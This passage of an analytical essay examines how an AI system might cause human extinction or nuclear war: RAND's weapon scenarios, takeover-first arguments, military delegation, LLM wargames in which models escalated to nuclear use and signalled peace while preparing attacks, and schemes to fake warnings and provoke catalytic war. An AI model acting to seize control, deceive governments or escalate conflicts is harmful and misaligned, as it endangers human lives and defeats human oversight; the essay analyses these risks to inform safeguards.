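The team separated deliberate heating from ordinary climate change. Vermeer argues that faster emissions of carbon dioxide could cause terrible suffering, but that people would find somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. In a survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh mostly agrees that the direct risk of extinction from ordinary warming is very low, but also notes that the climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues complain that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". In one model, clouds that cool the planet broke up once carbon dioxide reached roughly three times its present level, adding another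 8°C of warming. The modellers stressed how uncertain this was.

Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave no part of the Earth fit for humans. This scenario came closest to refuting the team's own hypothesis, and The Sociable quotes the team calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

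The hypothesis was about AI, though, and the authors found it unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run chemical production on a vast scale while hiding its purpose, the factories and the effects. An industry approaching the size of the plastics industry needs raw materials, power, workers and transport, and thousands of people would know it existed. Scientists would also have a good chance of noticing the gases, because they routinely measure what is in the atmosphere.

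The scenario is therefore so hard because the AI system must act in secret, which it would not need to do if no one could interfere with it. A system that already controlled industry could build the factories openly. The heat would not stop it either, as long as its own machines could keep running.

### Armed drones

RAND did not include drones among its three technologies, but armies already make them in large numbers. While a warhead destroys an area, a drone with a camera and suitable software can look for an individual person, follow them and attack. In principle, a large enough fleet could go after the scattered survivors who would keep the other scenarios from killing everyone.

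It is easy to underestimate how hard it would be to kill everyone. Suppose that drones swept the whole planet repeatedly, killing 90% of the remaining people each time. The first sweep would kill more than seven billion of the world's eight billion people, but it would take ten sweeps to leave fewer than one. In the eighth, the drones would be searching the world's 150 million square kilometres of land for about 800 people.

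The success rate wouldn't stay at 90%. The survivors of the first few sweeps would be in mines, cellars, caves and dense forest, or on islands the drones had not yet reached, and they would know that drones were hunting them. Drones are good at attacking soldiers in the open along a known front, but searching every building and cave on Earth is a very different job.

Small drones also need nearby bases, because they run out of power quickly, and factories and spare parts, because they break. People run almost all of this today, so a fleet that killed its own mechanics and power-station engineers would soon be grounded, with most of its search unfinished.

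A short campaign with mass-produced drones could thus kill a huge number of people, particularly in cities, without coming close to extinction. Extinction would be more plausible if the AI system were self-sustaining. With robots to build and repair the drones, it would have no deadline, and survivors would have to stay hidden for the rest of their lives and raise their children in hiding. Living in remote places offers much less protection against an attack that can go on for centuries than against a short one.

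### What if control comes first?

The Existential Risk Observatory has this situation in mind when it says that RAND got the order wrong. It argues that an AI would first take control, as conquerors do, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

The bombing of Rotterdam, its example, killed roughly one person for every 7,800 inhabitants of the Netherlands. At that rate, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue the whole world. That number shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the Netherlands had one government that could surrender for everybody, whereas the world has nearly 200, nine of them with nuclear weapons. Germany also had soldiers to occupy the country, and Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs.

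If an AI system had won and nobody could take its power away, the obstacles RAND describes would shrink. It would not need to hide its factories or kill everyone before people could react. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or mislead a small group about the purpose of the weapons they were making. In many genocides, the killers needed only simple weapons because they already controlled the territory. An AI system that was secure in its position could also leave isolated communities for a hundred years before killing them. It might not need weapons at all. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to just 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. Humans caused many of the others unintentionally, by clearing land, hunting, and carrying rats and cats to islands.

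RAND's defenders can answer that this changes the question. The RAND team asked whether AI could cause extinction with the means it examined, and the Observatory replies that AI could take over, after which extinction would be easy. It is hard to dispute that anyone with complete and permanent control over humanity could kill everyone. Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that AI could gain that control, which requires evidence about computer security, persuasion, robots and the resistance of states, and has little to do with how lethal weapons are.

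The reply also depends on the AI system wanting people dead after it has won. Conquerors usually spare the people they defeat because they want taxes, labour or obedience. An AI system that could run its own economy might want none of these, so the habits of human conquerors are weak evidence that it would spare people, though they give no reason to think it would kill them.

RAND's findings and the Observatory's reply are compatible. RAND gives good reasons to think that an AI system without secure control of the world would struggle to kill everyone in a single campaign, whether with nuclear weapons, disease or drones. The Observatory gives a good reason not to treat those findings as an upper limit on the danger. The findings can therefore reassure people who think takeover is very unlikely, but they should give almost no comfort to those who think it likely.

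### Three examples, and time to respond

The Observatory's complaint that RAND examined only three methods is logically sound, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects science to make even more destructive weapons possible.

RAND's examples do suggest what any new weapon would have to achieve. It would have to find people wherever they were, spread to them without help, or make the whole planet unlivable. Greater explosive power alone would not be enough, because people live in so many different places. Even an inventor cleverer than any human would face that problem. This leaves fewer weapons to worry about, but it doesn't rule them all out. The heating scenario is a reason for caution, because it shows that an ordinary industrial product could in principle kill everyone, which 12,000 nuclear warheads probably couldn't do.

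A combination of weapons might succeed where each alone would fail. The Sociable quotes RAND's authors as saying that a determined attacker might well use several methods together, so that one killed the people another had missed. Their separate verdicts on each weapon therefore don't show that a combination would fail. Combining methods makes an attack harder to organise and hide, though, and several methods would miss people in the remotest places for the same reason, which is that hardly anyone goes there.

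RAND also expects threats on this scale to unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond. This is most convincing for the heating scenario, where building the factories and making the gases would take years. Even there, people would have to respond early, because the gases would stay in the air for many generations. In the nuclear and disease scenarios, the slow stage comes last. Missiles cross the world in about half an hour, and the famine follows over years. A disease could sweep through the cities in months, and the search for isolated villages would come later. People would therefore have the most warning of the final stage, when the fewest people, laboratories and working governments would be left to respond.

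Vermeer recommends shrinking nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent heat-trapping gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would also help against human attackers, so they are worth taking whatever one believes about AI. But treaties, inspectors and disease surveillance work only while people are in charge of them. If an AI system had already taken control, a slow threat would give the AI more time as well as people.

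## How could an AI come to direct weapons?

RAND's researchers assumed that their AI system could already launch every nuclear weapon, so they did not have to explain how it had gained control of them. An AI system could come to direct weapons in three broad ways: armed forces could hand decisions over to it, it could break into weapons that people control, or it could get new ones made.

Only a hostile and very capable AI could take weapons by breaking in, because it would have to get past the people who guard them and keep control while those people tried to take them back. It also couldn't do much with most weapons on its own, because crews have to load, fuel and repair them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI takeover, a social media system gets its first robots by emailing a robotics company to ask for drones and humanoids that will entertain its viewers. The company supplies them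 at a discount for the publicity. The system later gains many more robots over the internet, but it still needs a large minority of humanity to fight on its side before it wins.

Making new weapons takes factories, materials and workers who won't question what they're doing. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with governments uses robots instead of people to build and run a secret laboratory. But the company's leaders give the order. An AI system acting alone would need its own robots or workers it had deceived, so it would face the problem of self-sufficiency early.

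Delegation, in which armed forces hand decisions over to an AI system, requires the fewest assumptions. The armed forces install the system themselves, so nobody has to break in. The system has to be fast and cheap enough for commanders to prefer it, and they have to worry that an enemy will act first, but it need not be superintelligent, hide anything or have aims of its own. In 2022 nuclear experts and nuclear-armed states broadly agreed that AI should not make launch decisions. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, was unsure whether that agreement would hold against the temptation to move first.

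Delegation is also weaker evidence about hostile AI. If machines follow their owners' rules and a disaster results, the machines haven't turned against anyone. But if a hostile system appeared later, many armed machines would already be taking orders from software, so the system would have far more to gain by breaking in.

### Red lines that set each other off

Critch and Tsimerman's story of drone fleets is the fullest account of how delegation alone could lead to catastrophe. In it, robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries depend less on trade with one another. Each government comes to see its relations with the others as expendable, assumes they think the same, and arms itself.

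In one scenario, governments favor drones because they cost less than soldiers and no soldier dies when one crashes. At first people steer them remotely. Later the fleets grow to tens of millions, and commanders hand nearly all control to AI systems, which can coordinate that many machines. Leaders also write red lines into the software, so that a fleet attacks immediately if a rival crosses one. They tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough.

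The rules cover little at first, but the counterattacks are out of proportion to the offence. One country's counterattack therefore crosses a more serious red line set by its rival, the rival's fleet responds, and the fighting spreads. Leaders who want to stop find it technically difficult, and voters see it as weakness. The machines keep fighting, and almost everyone dies, including the people they were meant to defend.

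This story depends on disproportionate replies, because automatic retaliation spirals only if the replies keep growing more violent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each reply is one and a half times as violent as the attack before it. The tenth reply is then about 58 times as violent as the original incident. If each reply is only 80% as violent as the attack before it, the tenth is about a tenth as violent as the original incident, and the fighting dies out.

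A government might write rules like that because a threat deters better if the enemy believes it, and a machine won't back down out of fear. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because they reduced human control. This finding gives leaders a rational motive to give up the ability to change their minds.

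The less convincing step is that nobody manages to stop the fighting. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive US share prices down by about 9% within minutes, and prices began to recover after one futures market automatically paused trading for five seconds. No authority can impose a pause on two armies the way an exchange can on its traders, but governments could agree on pauses beforehand and build them into their own fleets. The story works only if governments neglect to do this for years while handing over more and more control.

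The fleets would also have to rearm without human labour. The automated mines and factories at the start of the story make this possible, but nothing like them exists yet.

### When people only approve

A war could also escalate out of control without autonomous weapons. Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, imagines a "flash war" between the United States and China in which AI systems only give advice. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel and sinks it. False information floods social media, and both countries' forces begin to move. At 07:20 the American system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system interprets the increase in American military communications as a sign of a coming attack and advises striking first at US bases in the Pacific. Chinese leaders agree at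 07:50, and by 07:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike.

The crisis takes 85 minutes and kills millions. Afterwards, the designers of both systems can't explain the advice. Humans approve each strike, but the leaders have only minutes to decide, with little independent information and confidently worded advice from a machine.

This is fiction, and Johnson chose every step. He also describes ways in which AI could make a crisis safer, such as giving commanders a better picture of events and therefore more time to think. But faster analysis gives them more time to think only if they don't use the time saved to act sooner.

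The usual example of a person using that time well is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that his console showed five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. Petrov judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz think Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed on the warning, but no one can be that sure, because his superiors might have doubted it too.

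Arithmetic supports Petrov's caution. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, around 99% of the alarms will be false. An officer who sees only a high confidence score may not realise this, and so may not wait for other evidence. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that the newest systems make the problem worse, because nobody can reconstruct how those systems reach their conclusions. They favour nuclear warning systems that slow down when a signal looks odd. That would reduce the risk of war by mistake, but commanders who fear losing their missiles in a surprise attack would be reluctant to accept the delay.

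### What armed forces delegate now

Some weapons can already fire by themselves. Johnson mentions the Super Aegis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun with a fully autonomous mode. But most military AI in recent wars has helped people find and choose targets.

The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that the US military had used AI more in the war with Iran than in any previous war. Its Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combined data from many sources and recommended possible operations. In Gaza, according to Nazir and Imtiaz, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produced targets faster than analysts could check them independently. An Indian officer claimed 94% accuracy for an AI targeting system in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that this could mean one wrong strike in 17, in a region where a strike on the wrong missile site might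 look like an attack on a nuclear arsenal. (To know whether AI had made such mistakes more likely, one would also need the error rate of people doing the same work.)

As far as is publicly known, people still approve these attacks, but how much judgment they exercise depends on how much time they give each target. An officer who clears hundreds of targets in a day, rather than spending an hour on one, is mostly trusting the software.

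American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. It also requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons.

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Only the president can order their use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to take part in carrying out the president's decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states,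 all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over who should set the limits for other weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

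Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law is meant to cover. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled.

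The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself, within the law, how to use Claude, but none of this shows that it planned to let Claude fire weapons. Its case for deciding is reasonable, because an officer can't rely on a system that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. But American policy on autonomous weapons is permissive, so a supplier's terms can prohibit uses that the law allows. If the department can exclude a supplier over such terms, other suppliers have a reason to ask for fewer restrictions.

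### What Trump and Xi agreed

A government that worries about falling behind might delegate less to AI if its rivals promised to do the same. The United States and China have made some progress towards this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in a written statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Nazir and Imtiaz note that the agreement covers the final decision but not the warning and communication systems that inform it.

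Xi and Donald Trump made more written commitments in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. All three could help calm a crisis, but none limits what either side may hand over to a machine.

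The promise from their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was broader. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no written text of the agreement. Xi called at the summit for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

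Bessent's wording would permit Johnson's flash war, in which both countries kill millions but a human being approves every strike. It might also permit Critch and Tsimerman's drone fleets, since leaders approve the red lines in advance. To rule these cases out, an agreement would have to specify when the human decides, with what information and with how much time. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether an officer in another country's command centre is weighing a recommendation or just accepting it.

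### What models do with the decision

If armed forces did let AI make such decisions, how it behaved in a crisis would matter a great deal. Researchers can test this with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the best-known experiment. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes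 replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent that it was an accident.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed each step. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military forces in a battle area rather than against an enemy's cities.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
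|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. In the last column, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate and began by the fourth turn.

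Eight of the options involved giving way, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Threats also worked badly, with the opponent backing down only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once they rose, it went further than announced in well over half of its moves.

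For anyone thinking of delegating to an AI, the most important result may be how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of those matches. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious.

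Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested a wider range of situations in August 2026. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to not escalate, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

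In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies, and models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Their inconsistency is harder to defend. Models gave the same answer on all five attempts for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

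These results fit an earlier pattern. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested models in wargames between invented countries and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models can be more aggressive. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the models or the experts would have used nuclear weapons first.

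### Is a wargame like a war?

Payne's models were playing roles that encouraged boldness. One of the two states had a risk-taking leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly following instructions when it praised its own unpredictability while playing that leader. Every game also produced a winner, and a model that treats such a crisis as a game to be won has little reason to surrender.

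That weakens the experiment as a forecast of what a model would do with real missiles, but it is still useful because armed forces would also give a model a role, a goal and a description of the enemy. A general might well write "do not lose this territory" into the instructions, and Payne's games are evidence of what can follow. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the exact system an armed force plans to use, with its instructions and tools, since it may behave differently from the basic model.

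The rules of each test also affect the results. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. Part of the gap arises because each game offered many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest presumably comes from the setting, which included opponents who deceive and retaliate, losses that build up, and a deadline. Real crises have all of these, which is a reason to take Payne's design seriously. They also have allies, private messages and advisers who argue, and neither test represents those well.

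Wording also had an effect, though a smaller one. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Critics can take this as proof that the results reflect how the questions were worded. It is also a practical problem for commanders, because whoever writes the report given to a model could unintentionally change its advice.

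Another objection is that people also escalate in wargames. In Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon exercise in 1983, limited American nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange, according to Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part. Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those leaders knew that real people would die. The fair comparison is with people playing the same game, and Payne's tournament had no human players.

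Lamparth and colleagues did make such a comparison, and the models did worse, but those models are now at least two years old. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers either, and they recommend, as a next step, collecting experts' responses to the same scenarios. Until somebody does that, nobody can say whether a model that recommends threatening or using nuclear weapons in 23% of its answers is more dangerous than the officers it would be advising.

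## Could an AI trick states into fighting each other?

An AI system could try to set two nuclear-armed states against each other by convincing each that the other was attacking, for example by faking missile launches. RAND's Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon judged that AI deceiving the people who can authorise nuclear use was a serious risk but not an extinction threat. According to The Sociable, they also considered "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary. These could lead officials to expect the worst of a rival long before any crisis.

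### An idea from the Cold War

Strategists call a war between two states a catalytic war if a third party deliberately triggers it. In chemistry, a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged, as the third party hopes to. Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND, listed catalytic war in 1962 as one of four ways a war could begin, along with accident, misjudgment and a calculated first strike. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, collects the relevant passages. Kahn also warned that "arranged accidents" would become more likely once small nations had nuclear weapons. The main fear at the time was that one of them would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

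The compendium gives the First World War as an example, but it fits loosely. The men who plotted to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off a war between great powers, but there is little sign that they wanted one on that scale. The murder was also real, not faked. No one has ever started a nuclear war this way.

The political scientist Vipin Narang (2010) uses "catalytic" differently in *Posturing for Peace?*, as the name for one of three nuclear postures that regional powers adopt. Arms Control Wonk (2015) describes this posture as "designed to prompt the intervention of a patron". A small nuclear state in trouble tries to get help from a superpower, usually the United States, by signaling that it might use its weapons. Pakistan had this posture until 1998. Unlike such a state, Kahn's plotter wants to stay hidden and wants the war to happen.

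### Why James Johnson thinks it could work now

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many analysts thought Kahn's version unworkable. A plotter seemed to need a bomb to start a nuclear war between two other states, and terrorists were unlikely to get one. Johnson argues that digital technology removes this requirement because a plotter could instead corrupt the information that leaders rely on, which is cheaper than building a bomb and open to far more people. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, says that the book extends the danger to states without nuclear weapons and to non-state groups.

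Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, includes three invented cases. In one, a group attacks the computer systems of two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. In another, false satellite images seem to show a country moving its mobile missile launchers during a crisis, and its rival strikes first. In the third, hired hackers plant a fake video of one country's generals plotting an attack, and the other country's AI-assisted intelligence service takes it as genuine.

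In all three cases, people misuse AI, but the same reasoning applies if an AI system is plotting on its own. Today's models will at least try this kind of deception. In Payne's wargames, models signalled peace while preparing to attack, although they were playing against other models.

There is little evidence that any of this would work on a government. Johnson cites a 2014 hoax in which people in Louisiana received text messages about a chemical explosion that hadn't happened, and a 2017 video claiming that an American bomber had dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Both show that people can spread alarming fakes, but neither started a fight. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, concedes that arguments like these are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

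### Five things have to go right

For the plot to succeed:

1. A false signal must reach the people who decide, or the people who advise them.
2. They must believe it.
3. They must blame the rival state and not the plotter.
4. They must respond with force before anyone exposes the deception.
5. The rival must hit back, and the violence must grow instead of dying out.

Producing a false signal is relatively easy. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* describes a bogus newspaper front page that circulated around the time of a recent conflict between India and Pakistan. Its jumbled text and misspelt web address suggest that someone may have made it with AI, and a better system would avoid such mistakes. Getting a false signal into military channels is much harder, but experts at a workshop covered in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks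 of Nuclear War* (2018) worried that an enemy could break into an AI tool that commanders might consult before a nuclear strike and feed it false data.

Research that Johnson cites in the Modern War Institute article suggests that people accept a fake more because it fits their existing beliefs than because they are gullible. A plotter would therefore do best with a lie that leaders already half expect, and would have a better chance during a crisis. Gradual "soft" disinformation beforehand could make the lie easier to believe.

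Blame is easier to misdirect than it might seem. Johnson notes that leaders tend to see an adversary as more centralised and coordinated than it is, so they may not consider whether an outsider was responsible. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, takes an example from Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which Egypt bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against the Soviet Union. But the blamed state has to be a believable culprit. Few pairs of nuclear states are hostile enough for that, and those pairs also watch each other most closely.

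The response has to come quickly, so Johnson worries about "launch on warning", a policy of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. A government that follows this policy has minutes to decide, whereas others can wait to see whether any warheads land.

Experts disagree most about whether the violence would then escalate. Kahn thought that if nuclear powers had reliable control over their forces, they would probably be extraordinarily cautious after a first nuclear exchange, even a deliberate one. Schelling added that a government which suspected the war had begun by mistake would care less about revenge and more about limiting the damage. Johnson is less hopeful, citing research which found that people retaliate out of a desire for revenge even when they gain nothing by it.

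The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan shows how far a third party can push two nuclear states with a real attack. In February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. A militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility, and India blamed Pakistan as well as the group. Twelve days later India bombed a target inside Pakistan, and the next day Pakistan launched air strikes and shot down an Indian jet. Both sides then stopped, and Pakistan returned the pilot it had captured. Johnson describes this as dangerously close to catastrophe, though the fighting that the attack provoked ended without the use of nuclear weapons.

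Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 50% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. A single plot would have about a 3% chance of working. But an AI system could try again, and with twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one worked would be about 47%. Real attempts would not be independent, because each plot that came to light would make leaders more suspicious of the next alarm and might prompt investigators to look for whoever was behind it.

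### A fake story and a real threat

In December 2016 a website called AWDNews published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's Defence Ministry denied the story in a reply to Asif on Twitter the next day, the Taipei Times (2016) reported.

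It was a crude fake. The minister it quoted, Moshe Yaalon, had resigned in May, as Dunya News (2016) pointed out, and Asif's staff could have discovered this in a minute. The incident shows that a senior official in a nuclear-armed state can believe a poor forgery, blame the wrong country and make a nuclear threat in public without checking. This is evidence against the view that such officials are too well informed to be fooled.

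The episode doesn't show that the forgery came close to causing a war. Asif posted a message but gave no order to any missile crew. Israel and Pakistan are far apart and were not in a crisis with each other. One public denial corrected the story, and Asif deleted the tweet, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. There is also no evidence that whoever wrote the story was trying to start a war. The Initiative was more worried about a similar fake appearing during a diplomatic crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and a denial is harder to believe.

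### The alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm involved a different part of the chain, because the signal came from the Soviet Union's own warning system. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded in the bunker on 26 September 1983 and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen.

Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launch. His decision therefore rested on more than courage or luck. A deliberate deceiver would try to remove both reasons for doubt by faking a large attack and the radar data to confirm it.

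The United States had a larger false alarm in November 1979, when a training scenario got into a live computer and warning centres saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations and found no missiles. This large, realistic false attack also failed to fool the officers, but nobody was tampering with the satellites at the same time.

These cases give reason to expect that people would doubt an alarm, at least in peacetime, but they are weaker evidence about a crisis. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, which Johnson blames on too few institutional checks. The record is also biased, because an all-out nuclear war started by a false alarm might have left nobody to write about it. None of the three alarms came from an opponent who had studied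 why earlier ones failed.

### Would the safeguards hold against something cleverer?

Schelling's answer to catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two states into fighting, was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He discussed third-party mischief alongside accidents, and the same reasoning applies to both. If a leader has to decide, a country can protect itself by making it safe to decide slowly, even if it can't stop every false signal.

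Weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, make it safe for a government to wait, because it can still retaliate later. Its rival knows this, so the rival has less reason to fear a panicked strike and can wait too. Schelling gave the example of bombers kept constantly in the air. Even if they had more accidents than bombers on the ground, they might make war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely airborne would be under less pressure to react to a doubtful warning.

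Waiting to see whether missiles land protects a government against a fake attack, and this protection depends very little on how intelligent the deceiver is. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that can hold off responding for that long will find out that the attack was false. A superintelligence could make the warning more convincing, but it could not cause explosions without real weapons.

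AI could still make waiting feel less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-based intelligence work may make an enemy's missiles and submarines much easier to locate. Countries that fear losing their weapons would then keep them closer to hair-trigger alert and take even ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. A deceiver could exploit the same fear, perhaps without finding any submarines, by convincing an admiral that the enemy had found them. Johnson adds that submarines are exposed to malicious software during construction or repair, so even a force that survives might not be under reliable control.

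Some countries also start with less time to react. Missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes. India has traditionally kept its warheads separate from its missiles, which delays any launch, but South Asian Voices (2026) warns that India may come to feel it no longer can as nuclear readiness rises in China and Pakistan. India and Pakistan would therefore be easier to set against each other than the United States and Russia.

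Checking one sensor against another is more vulnerable to a clever attacker than waiting is. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radar detects the missile in flight, so a deceiver would have to fake two kinds of measurement, on separate networks, and make them agree. That would be very difficult, but breaking into computers is among the things a superintelligence would be best at. More sensors would help only if they didn't share software, suppliers or communication lines. The US Congress has ordered a review of safeguards against mistaken nuclear use, including use after a false warning. Arms Control Today reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants other nuclear powers to carry out their own reviews.

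Leaders can also call each other, as Washington and Moscow have been able to do on a dedicated line since 1963. A call offers limited reassurance, because a government that really was attacking would deny it too. If an AI could imitate a president's voice, leaders might distrust even a genuine call. Schelling preferred evidence that doesn't rest on anyone's word. He proposed that each side let the other's observers watch its forces during an emergency, and that the two stand down together on an agreed schedule, so that neither had to go first. An AI acting remotely would find it hard to fool an observer standing beside an empty runway. But Schelling admitted that observers could also help an enemy choose its targets.

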